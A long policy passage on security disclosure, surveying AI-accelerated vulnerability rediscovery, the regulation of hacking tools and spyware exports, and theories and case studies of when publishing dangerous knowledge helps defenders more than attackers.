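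The case for keeping a vulnerability secret is strongest when the agency has a specific target and few people in its own country use the product. EternalBlue fell far short of the second condition, because it exploited a flaw in Windows, which runs on so many computers in American companies, hospitals and government offices. The NSA could perhaps have defended keeping the flaw secret for a few months, but five years is much harder to defend, especially since the agency could not keep its own tools safe.

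### AI and the life of a secret flaw

AI has almost certainly made rediscovery more common, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Intelligence agencies were presumably keeping some of those flaws secret, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many. The duplicate reports reaching the Linux developers are more direct evidence.

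Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that his AI agents could locate an unpatched flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, took this to mean that a rumour is enough to find a flaw. This is a problem for the VEP's compromise of warning only selected organisations, because a leaked vague warning could now be nearly as useful to an attacker as the full details. The case was not an independent rediscovery, however, since Madhavapeddy already knew that a flaw existed.

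People who trade in exploits have noticed the change too. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the security firm Margin Research, D'Antoine (2026) argues that a secret flaw in software that AI models search heavily is no longer a true zero-day. She calls it a "half-day" because the maker doesn't know about it yet, but the buyer should expect it to lose its value sooner. She gives no measured rate for this loss, and her firm has a commercial interest in the subject. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a related prediction by the cryptographer Matthew Green that governments may have fewer flaws left to exploit if software companies use AI to find and patch their own.

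Faster rediscovery makes each secret flaw less valuable and more dangerous to keep. AI can also help an agency find replacements, so the agency loses less by reporting a flaw. But reporting does less good if the maker is too overwhelmed to write a patch. An agency might reasonably prioritise reporting flaws in products whose makers can fix them quickly, though that would leave users of neglected software exposed.

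The United States has begun to deal with the flood of new flaws. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which led to a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, Gold Eagle checks AI-discovered flaws, removes duplicates and helps to get the flaws patched. The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it together. Companies take part voluntarily, unlike product makers in China, who must report flaws to the state within two days. But the NSA is part of the Department of War, so companies that take part have to trust the NSA not to keep the most useful flaws for itself.

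The VEP is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it as long as the administration tells the congressional intelligence committees. In early 2025 Jason Healey, the former bank employee who recalled the SQL Slammer worm, worried that the new administration might make secrecy the default. By September 2026 he was more concerned about AI. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process.

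The yearly review is an obvious candidate. At the rate RAND found, about one in 18 of the flaws kept secret would become known to someone else before the board looked at them again. If the rate rose to 50%, half would. The board must act faster when it learns that someone is exploiting a flaw, but Bilge and Dumitras found that such attacks can go unnoticed for months.

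## Restricting hacking tools and intrusion software

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with one flaw at a time. A general hacking tool can search for or exploit many flaws, most of them already public, and its users need much less skill than the people who found those flaws. Since the 1990s, developers, police forces and governments have tried to keep such tools useful to security staff while denying them to intruders.

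### The release of SATAN

On 5 April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, a free network scanner, on the internet. It checked computers for about a dozen well-known weaknesses. According to *What SATAN Is* (1995), which was taken from an announcement the month before the release, it reported the weaknesses without exploiting them and explained how to fix each one.

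In a public message, Venema and Farmer called SATAN "a two-edged sword". They argued that intruders had long exploited the weaknesses it detects and already had much more capable tools. They wrote that they also had such tools but did not intend to release them.

Many experts expected a disaster. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), an article sponsored by a free-speech group, collects their predictions. Paul Cubbage, an industry analyst, compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, thought the internet might soon be "completely wrecked". Even Farmer expected some people to suffer serious damage. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which had examined an early copy, was calmer. It noted that the weaknesses were not new, but an easy tool for finding them increased the danger to anyone who had not fixed them.

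Farmer lost his job as head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the plan. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that a vice president and some lawyers had offered him three ways to stay: give SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a product, or not release it. He refused all three. A limited release might not have kept SATAN from intruders, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy.

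Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) cheerfully reported in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet was still there. He thought SATAN was too big and awkward for most hackers. In the same message he announced a new version of his own scanner, ISS, which he said was smaller and checked for more weaknesses.

Better evidence comes from *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (Howard, 1997), a doctoral dissertation based on CERT/CC's records. Of 4,299 incidents, 21 had records that included a mention of SATAN and 93 had records that included a mention of ISS. ISS had been available since 1993 and SATAN for only the last nine months of the period, so the monthly rates were closer, at roughly three incidents for ISS and a little over two for SATAN. But CERT/CC's staff did not record attackers' methods systematically, and fewer than a fifth of the records include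 a mention of any tool, so the true numbers were probably higher.

The total number of incidents did not jump either. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) counted 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3%, compared with 75% the year before. Howard's own count fell slightly. This is weak evidence that SATAN was harmless, since CERT/CC gave other reasons for the slowdown. Victims were reporting to newer response teams or handling incidents themselves, and CERT/CC staff had become better at recognising when several reports described one large incident.

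A month after SATAN's release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, but suggested that they still would. Later testimony partly supported him. Richard Pethia, who ran CERT/CC and had once been Farmer's boss, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that automated tools let even "technically naive" intruders search the internet for particular vulnerabilities, though he did not single out SATAN.

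Farmer's hope that the tool would push administrators to fix their systems proved little more accurate than Parker's fears. In late 1996 he used SATAN and some extra tests to survey about 2,200 systems, mainly the websites of banks, newspapers, government bodies and other prominent organisations. Farmer (1996), in *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, found potentially serious vulnerabilities in nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, about twice the rate among systems he had picked at random. The scans would have left traces in the sites' logs, but he writes in *Testing methodology* that he received only three emails about them. Most of the administrators had apparently neither run the scanner nor noticed someone else running it.

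### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Farmer and Venema left working exploits out of SATAN, but Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, includes them. It is designed for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone try to break into its systems to find out whether an intruder could. The security company Rapid7 now maintains the free version and sells a more automated one. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, credit Metasploit with bringing exploits to many more people. They think it was still limited by its fixed collection of exploits and its reliance on a human to choose the target, and that AI agents weaken both limits.

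Cobalt Strike, a commercial product now owned by Fortra, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network, so that a company can test whether its staff would notice. Fortra vets its customers and restricts how they may use the program. Criminals got round this with "cracked" copies, usually older versions stolen and altered to run without a licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says these copies became popular with attackers in the mid-2010s. The training guides and videos that come with the product made it easier for beginners to use.

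In 2020, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control computers they had broken into. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that 1,441 of them ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, so two published security testing tools accounted for about a quarter of the total. These figures do not show how many attacks the tools made possible, because a skilled group without Cobalt Strike could write something similar or choose another program, though a less skilled one might have had to give up.

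In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats, obtained an American court order against the cracked copies. The order let them ask internet companies to disconnect the servers running the copies, partly on the ground that the criminals were infringing copyright. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked the copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries. Groups acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments had also used the copies.

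Police in several countries followed in June 2024, when they and their private partners targeted 690 cracked copies of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries and took down 593 in one week. By early 2025, according to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. By then, a copy that Fortra detected stayed online for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

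Fortra has an obvious interest in that result, and outside evidence supports it only in part. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike was the malicious program its investigators met most often for five years running, then fell to fourth in 2025. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) still links it to more than half of the servers running testing tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Most of that drop seems to come from counting more servers that run other tools, because Recorded Future had begun to track more tools and found only slightly fewer Cobalt Strike servers than before. RedGuard, for example, rose from about 2% of the total to 5%. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* also lists Cobalt Strike among the ten most common malicious programs in the first half of 2026.

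The campaign probably made cracked copies less reliable and pushed some criminals towards other programs. It hardly affected defenders, since paying customers kept the tool. The same method would not work against Metasploit, because its free version has no unlicensed copies to pursue.

### Germany's test of purpose

Germany tried to outlaw the tools themselves. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007, applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a computer program "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The original penalty was up to a year in prison.

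The law implemented part of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. The convention covers devices "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes and exempts authorised testing, but the German section has no such exemption. Its drafters said they did not mean to cover ordinary security tools, but purpose is not an inherent property of a program. Some German developers took their tools or exploits off the internet rather than risk a prosecutor deciding that they were meant for crime.

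The Federal Constitutional Court cleared up much of the confusion in May 2009. The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user had complained that the section made their work or interests criminal. The judges rejected the complaints as inadmissible because they thought the three ran no real risk of prosecution. They explained that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with the intention of committing these crimes, and that this intention must be visible from the outside, for instance in the program's design or the seller's advertising. A program is not covered just because it is suitable for crime. A tester who obtains real malicious software for a lawful test is also safe, because he is not preparing a crime.

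On this reading, SATAN, Metasploit and the licensed version of Cobalt Strike are all legal. But the law does little about the tools criminals use most, because many of them began as legitimate products, according to Recorded Future's figures. The law is more useful against someone who sells a password stealer and advertises it as one. A slightly more careful seller can call the same program a testing tool, although the court's wording would allow a judge to disregard that label.

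### What Wassenaar meant by intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, researchers and journalists found that European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that had replaced COCOM, agreed to a British proposal to control exports connected with "intrusion software".

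The definition of intrusion software is based on what the software does. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition does not mention the buyer, the victim or the victim's consent.

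The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it. They wanted to cover the control system that a spyware company sells to a police force, and the know-how behind it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, which would have made a traveller with an infected phone an exporter.

Controls on intrusion software also cause trouble for defenders. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a serious flaw in a program made by a German company. To prove that the flaw matters, she writes an exploit that gets past the program's protections and makes the program carry out her instructions, so the exploit meets the definition of intrusion software. Her report explains how the exploit works and how she built it, which may well be technical information for developing intrusion software. When she emails the report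 to Germany, she is exporting it. As with encryption, even showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office may count as an export.

Her employer's testing products had the same problem. A commercial penetration-testing program creates and delivers exploits, as a spyware system does, and the definition made no exception for attacks the customer had agreed to.

Published software and information were exempt, which helped Metasploit's free version but not the paid one. The exemption also favoured full disclosure over coordinated disclosure, because a researcher could post an exploit online for everyone, including attackers, without a licence, but might need one to share it privately with the manufacturer.

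### The American proposal and the renegotiation

The European Union adopted the controls at the end of 2014 without much protest. The US Commerce Department published its version in May 2015, which was broader in practice. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada, and few of the usual exceptions would have applied. The department would normally have refused a licence for products that included or supported zero-day exploits.

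The proposed rule received almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws with one another and with outsiders every day. Researchers pointed out that an attack can be over long before officials respond to a licence application. Some also noted that the rule would burden independent researchers most, because they had no export lawyers. That September Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that makers can fix them, because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with.

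Supporters of the controls replied that critics were reading the text too broadly and that no government meant to prosecute people for reporting bugs. They were probably right about governments' intentions, but a licensing rule applies to everyone it describes, and a company's lawyers will not advise it to rely on officials to apply the rule sensibly. American companies had already learned from the encryption rules that an informal assurance could take a long time to become a licence.

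The department withdrew its proposal, and in 2016 the United States set out to change the international text. Its negotiators included Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist. A first attempt that year achieved little, but in December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technical information would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to "cyber incident response", which means sharing what is needed to deal with an attack. They also narrowed the controls on products, replacing "operation" with "command and control" and excluding software that only delivers authorised updates.

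The exemption for disclosure covers reports to people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix, so the Texan researcher can now write to the German company without a licence. Her exploit has not changed, but whether the control applies now depends partly on whom she tells and why.

The United States finally adopted the controls in a rule issued in October 2021 and effective from March 2022. It lets companies export these products to most customers in most countries without applying for a licence. The main exceptions are government customers in countries that raise security concerns, such as China and Russia, and most other customers in some of those countries. Exporters also need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation. Like the encryption rules of 2000, the rule restricts exports based more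 on the customer than on the product.

Happe and colleagues still list the controls among rules that critics blame for hindering bug bounties and research across borders. The 2017 text removed the worst of these obstacles, but a small testing company with foreign customers still has to work out which rule covers it.

### The sellers of spyware

The controls did not stop the spyware trade, largely because exporters needed only a government's permission, and a government that liked the buyer or wanted the business could give it. Italy had granted the surveillance company Hacking Team a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016, the year after hackers published the company's emails and exposed its dealings with Sudan and other repressive governments. Israel does not belong to Wassenaar but follows its lists, and its defence ministry approved exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware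 turned up on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

However, the controls did give prosecutors grounds to bring charges. FinFisher, a spyware company in Munich, became insolvent in 2022 after German prosecutors investigated it and seized its accounts. In 2023, the prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The controls may also have prevented sales that companies never attempted because they expected a refusal, but no one can count these.

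In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on intrusion software, the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a named firm without a licence. The department said it listed the two because they had sold spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists. It added Intellexa and Cytrox, the companies behind the Predator spyware, to the list in 2023. That year President Biden also barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that foreign governments had misused or that threatened American security. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with an associate and several of his companies.

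Each of the approaches treats the same products differently:

| | Germany, as the court read the law | Wassenaar, 2013 text | American blacklisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scanner or testing tool | Legal | Exempt, because it is published | No effect |
| Paid testing tool | Legal | May need an export licence | No effect unless the seller is on the list |
| Exploit sent privately to a foreign software maker | Legal | May need an export licence | No effect unless the maker is on the list |
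| Spyware sold to a foreign government | Probably legal if meant for lawful searches | Needs an export licence | The seller loses American suppliers, and under sanctions also American banks |

Blacklisting barely affects researchers, because officials have to show what a particular company did rather than describe a technology. Showing this is slow, since somebody usually has to find the victims first. The seller can then rename itself or move its business to a new company.

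The listing did hurt NSO, which was already heavily in debt, by frightening off lenders and customers. In 2022 the company cut about 100 of its 700 staff and replaced its chief executive. That year the American defence contractor L3Harris also gave up talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. The listing does not explain all of NSO's troubles, because the company was also fighting a lawsuit from WhatsApp. In October 2025 an American judge banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, but cut the damages it owed from about $168 million to $4 million.

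Intellexa was harder to contain, and evidently could still get money and exploits after it was sanctioned. Researchers who tracked the servers for its Predator spyware saw activity drop after the sanctions and return within months. In December 2025 Google reported that the company was still selling to customers who could pay, and attributed 15 zero-days to it since 2021.

Washington also became less strict about spyware. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency revived a suspended contract with Paragon, another spyware maker with Israeli roots, and American investors bought control of NSO. On 30 December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa, though not on Dilian. Officials said the three had separated from the company. If they had, the sanctions ended as they are supposed to, but the decision came only weeks after Google's report.

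Recorded Future's review, published in March 2026, describes "rising use of mercenary spyware" and discusses Predator and Candiru's DevilsTongue separately. By then, the makers of both had been on the Entity List for more than two years. Some of the rise may come from better detection, since Recorded Future warns that its figures are hard to compare from year to year. The measures against named firms were expensive for NSO in particular, and probably deterred some investors while the American government seemed determined. Buyers could still find a supplier, in some cases the same one they had used before.

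## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a software flaw usually leads to a patch, but a published bomb design gives nobody a defence against the bomb. Legal scholars and political scientists have tried to explain why openness makes people safer in some fields and less safe in others. They all compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication, but they look at different reasons why one side gains more.

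### Why secrecy wears out

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, started from two slogans. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while Americans in the Second World War heard that loose lips sink ships. Swire thought that each could be right in its own setting. His 2004 article, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

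| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish, so that outsiders can find and fix mistakes | Public domain: publication hardly matters |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a difficult choice, often settled by telling only some people | Military: keep it secret |

Publishing favours defenders more often in computer security than in military security, mainly because computers face so many attacks. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a homeowner who hides a pit under leaves on the garden path. The first trespasser may fall in, but he can then tell everyone where the pit is. The homeowner can make every attack like a first attack by digging new pits in unpredictable places, but few software companies can do anything similar. Hackers can probe a popular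 program thousands of times with almost no effort and share what they learn.

A hidden camera stays useful longer than a hidden pit because an intruder can walk past it without noticing it. Swire therefore thought the case for openness was much weaker for surveillance. An intelligence agency's secret exploit falls somewhere between the pit and the camera. The target may never notice it, but a watchful target could copy it, as may have happened to the NSA's tools.

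On the Full Disclosure mailing list in September 2004, the security researcher Dave Aitel pointed out that anyone can run a program as many times as they need in order to attack it. Swire replied that this supported his own point about the number of attempts. Aitel answered that they meant different things by "attack". People who look for flaws in a program usually run it on their own computers, where they control everything, and break into someone else's machine only later. This damages the analogy with trespassing, because a software company learns nothing from an attacker's experiments at home, while a homeowner learns something from each trespasser.

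Swire also thought that open-source enthusiasts were too ready to assume that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to everyone who needs them. An army can spread defences without publicity because it knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders, but a software company with millions of unknown customers often cannot warn them without also warning attackers.

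### Two sides searching for the same weaknesses

After the attacks of September 2001 had made American agencies much more secretive, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* when a government should publish information that terrorists could use. Their answer depends on whether the information helps people look for unknown weaknesses or reveals one that the government already knows about.

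In one model, the government and terrorists both search for unknown weaknesses, the government to fix them and the terrorists to exploit them. Publishing general information, such as technical data about a power grid, speeds up both searches. But the longer the terrorists search, the more weaknesses the government will have fixed. If the government and outside experts search much faster than the terrorists, the terrorists do best to attack early, usually against a less valuable target. If the terrorists search much faster, publication helps only them.

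Fingerprint checks at the American border show how publication can help defenders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance figures from a government website to show that terrorists with poor-quality fingerprints could get past the system. Officers could fix this by taking prints of more fingers from anyone whose prints were poor, and the fix would work even if terrorists knew about it. The government adopted a version of the idea. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private.

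If the government already knows of a weakness, publishing it makes terrorists more likely to learn of it but can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that terrorists know of a weak point at a chemical plant, and a 50% chance that an attack would work. The chance that they know of it and could exploit it is then 40%. If publication raises the chance that they know to 95%, but shames the owner into improvements that halve the chance of success to 25%, the combined chance falls to about 24%. If the terrorists had only a 10% chance of knowing beforehand, publication would instead raise the combined chance from 5% to about 24%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the effect of publishing depends so much on what attackers already know.

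A government could avoid some of this risk by telling only the owner. Shapiro and Siegel expect this to work better for a known weakness than for general information, because officials know whom to tell. The owner may still do nothing, since much of the harm from an attack would fall on the neighbours. In 2005 Wein and Yifan Liu told officials and the dairy industry about weaknesses in the milk supply months before they planned to publish. The US health department then tried to stop publication. Shapiro and Siegel think this made sense only if the department knew that the industry had not fixed the weaknesses. Evidently the dairies had done little in response to a private warning without a deadline, as often happened with software makers.

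They generally prefer openness because they believe a whole society can out-think a terrorist group. This is reasonable for a small cell in hiding, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service with its own laboratories. Their evidence that officials keep too much secret is also indirect. Of the 186 homeland security officials they surveyed, 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if officials released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. An official who expects a backlash has a personal reason to keep quiet, even when publication would make an attack less likely to succeed.

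### Who already knows and who can get a fix

The most complete account is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating AI model that OpenAI had at first partly withheld. People on both sides had borrowed arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI research.

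Publication adds little to what attackers know if they can discover the same thing themselves or get it from one another. Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useful only to someone with a laboratory, money and years of experience. Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attacker, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid it.

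Defenders gain little from a publication about a danger they already knew about. A warning about one hidden flaw among thousands can be very valuable, but few people need to be told about a misuse that everyone can foresee. Defenders also need the skill to use the information. Publication helps them more if it gets additional people working on a solution.

Defenders may have no fix for a published weakness. Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, but others are part of how a system works, and some attacks are too powerful for any defence. A fix also has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw once for every visitor, but someone has to replace faulty locks one door at a time.

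Publication helps attackers of middling skill the most. Beginners may not be able to use the knowledge, and experts may not need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Attacker | Chance of being able to use the knowledge | Chance of not finding it alone | Chance that publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
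| Beginner | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Competent | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Expert | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A ready-made exploit brings in beginners, while a discovery that only a few of the world's best scientists could have made helps experts too. When an AI paper comes with code and a trained model, the paper's idea matters most to skilled groups, the code to less skilled ones, and the model to people who could not afford to train their own.

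Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detectors offer only partial protection. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered Grover's articles with a detector and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

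"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. That was reasonable for fake voices and fake news. It fits less well with newer models that find flaws in software, because a patch can fix each of those flaws if somebody has time to write it.

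### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. It is a simplification with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already have the knowledge and *a* the share of them who could use it. Their gain from publication is

(1 − *p*) × *a*

Let *q* be the chance that defenders already have the knowledge, *s* the chance that a fix exists, and *d* the share of systems (or people) that the fix reaches. The defenders' gain is

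(1 − *q*) × *s* × *d*

| | *p* | *a* | *q* | *s* | *d* | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Method for making a pathogen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Software flaw that AI helps attackers exploit before most owners patch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| The same, if AI has probably helped attackers find it already | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

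The results in the top two rows do not depend on exact numbers. Publishing the software flaw favours defenders as long as the patch reaches more than about 26% of systems. Publishing the pathogen method favours attackers even if every existing treatment reaches everyone, because the defenders' gain would still be only 0.18. Even then, publishing would favour defenders only if the chance that attackers already knew the method were more than 82%.

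AI makes the software case much less certain. As the last two rows show, faster exploits favour attackers, while faster rediscovery favours defenders. We cannot tell from the older studies of patching which effect is larger.

The two gains are in different units, since one is a share of attackers and the other a share of systems. A single attacker with a contagious disease could harm everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the size of the possible harm as magnifying both sides. That leaves the balance unchanged, but a wrong estimate of it would do far more harm with a pathogen than with a flaw in a small website.

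### Master keys

Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, turned to mechanical locks in 2002. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats have a master key that opens every door, while each ordinary key opens only one. Blaze found that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key with a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) describes how he spent some months quietly telling locksmiths, police and security specialists about the method. He published in January 2003 because he had evidence that the details were already circulating among criminals.

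In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recounts that angry locksmiths wrote to tell him that everyone already knew the technique and that it was far too dangerous to publish. He found the two complaints contradictory, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote that the technique was more than a century old and that the trade taught it in courses on master keys. Blaze also heard of internet postings up to 15 years old that described how to make master keys. There is therefore better evidence that some wrongdoers already knew the technique than there was for Hobbs's lock-picking method in 1851, though most tenants with a grudge probably didn't know it.

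Blaze knew of no simple and complete fix for the weakness except giving up master keys, which is inconvenient in a large building and requires changing the locks one by one. In terms of the worked comparison, *a* was high, because the method took little skill, and *d* was very low. On those figures alone, publication probably helped attackers more at first.

Blaze's best argument concerns the longer term. He had heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Locks that resisted the attack existed, but customers did not know why they should buy them, so few did. If someone had published the method fifty years earlier, many buildings might have had better locks by 2003. Publication did at least alert some customers. In *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, Windle urged building managers to review their master-key systems. The simple calculation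 misses most of this benefit because it counts only systems fixed soon after publication.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Nuclear weapon designs come closest to Swire's military corner. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help a country shelter its people. Countries with nuclear weapons may deter one another, which gives governments a reason to want them, but deterrence is hardly a defence against a bomb.

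An American court faced a similar question in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from public sources, but the government argued that the law made such information secret wherever it came from. In March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article while the case continued.

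Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he feared the article might help "a medium size nation to move faster". Such a nation was in what Shevlane and Dafoe would call the Goldilocks zone four decades later, between the great powers, which already had the bomb, and terrorists, who could not have built one from any article.

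The judge's reasoning was sound, but he overestimated how secret the design was. If a journalist could work it out from public sources, a country with its own nuclear physicists probably could too. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, after the order had delayed it by about eight months.

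### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had reached a similar result. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

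The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board could make recommendations but had no legal power over publication. In December it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board recognised the research might help with vaccines and with monitoring birds for dangerous mutations, but did not think these benefits justified the risk.

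The board was willing to share the details with some people. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give authorised researchers full access, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said people with a legitimate need should get the information. The case fits Swire's information-sharing category because scientists watching for the virus in wild birds needed to know which mutations to look for, and the same knowledge could help someone make the virus.

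The plan failed because no agency would decide who should have the details and send them out, as the board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths*. In February 2012 a group of 22 scientists and health officials meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The board then looked at revised papers with more information about how easily the viruses spread, decided the research was less dangerous than it had seemed, and recommended publishing both in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

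Shapiro and Siegel had warned two years earlier that selective sharing is hard to organise when many people in different places need the information. A team that studied how companies screen orders for DNA dealt with this problem before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers made the paper public but sorted the more sensitive data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, handles requests for this material. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want it for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The researchers also arranged an endowment to pay for the service.

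This gives the work to a named organisation with money to do it, which the flu researchers lacked. It still depends on the committee judging strangers correctly, and nobody can take back a file once an approved user has passed it on.

### What the theories leave out

Nobody can measure most of these factors well. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on a security blog, called Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks things as high or low without numbers. Aitel complained that nobody could test Swire's claims. Shapiro and Siegel admit that some of the trade-offs, such as the future value of a scientific result, are "inherently unknowable". Even the flu board, whose members were experts, reversed its advice within about four months.

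This is a serious problem for close cases such as master keys, where different guesses give different answers. It matters less where one factor dominates. A bomb design wouldn't help people sheltering from the bomb under any plausible estimate, and deciding whether to publish an ordinary software flaw seldom requires a calculation once most users have installed the patch.

The theories also leave out much of the value of openness. Shevlane and Dafoe say that they weigh only security, and that publication may be worthwhile even when it makes misuse more likely. Open research helps other scientists, contributes to economic growth and lets the public see what researchers are doing. Morland's article had almost no defensive value. He wrote it to challenge the secrecy around nuclear weapons, and *The Progressive* argued that citizens could not debate the subject properly without knowing more.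 Warren saw no reason why that debate required technical details, and weighing the security benefits and risks of publication cannot settle that disagreement.

Another objection is that judging papers one at a time makes almost anything look harmless. Each paper adds only a little to what others have published, and a rival group may be about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipate this objection and tell researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also recommend judging a line of research by where it is likely to lead. Work on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornography.

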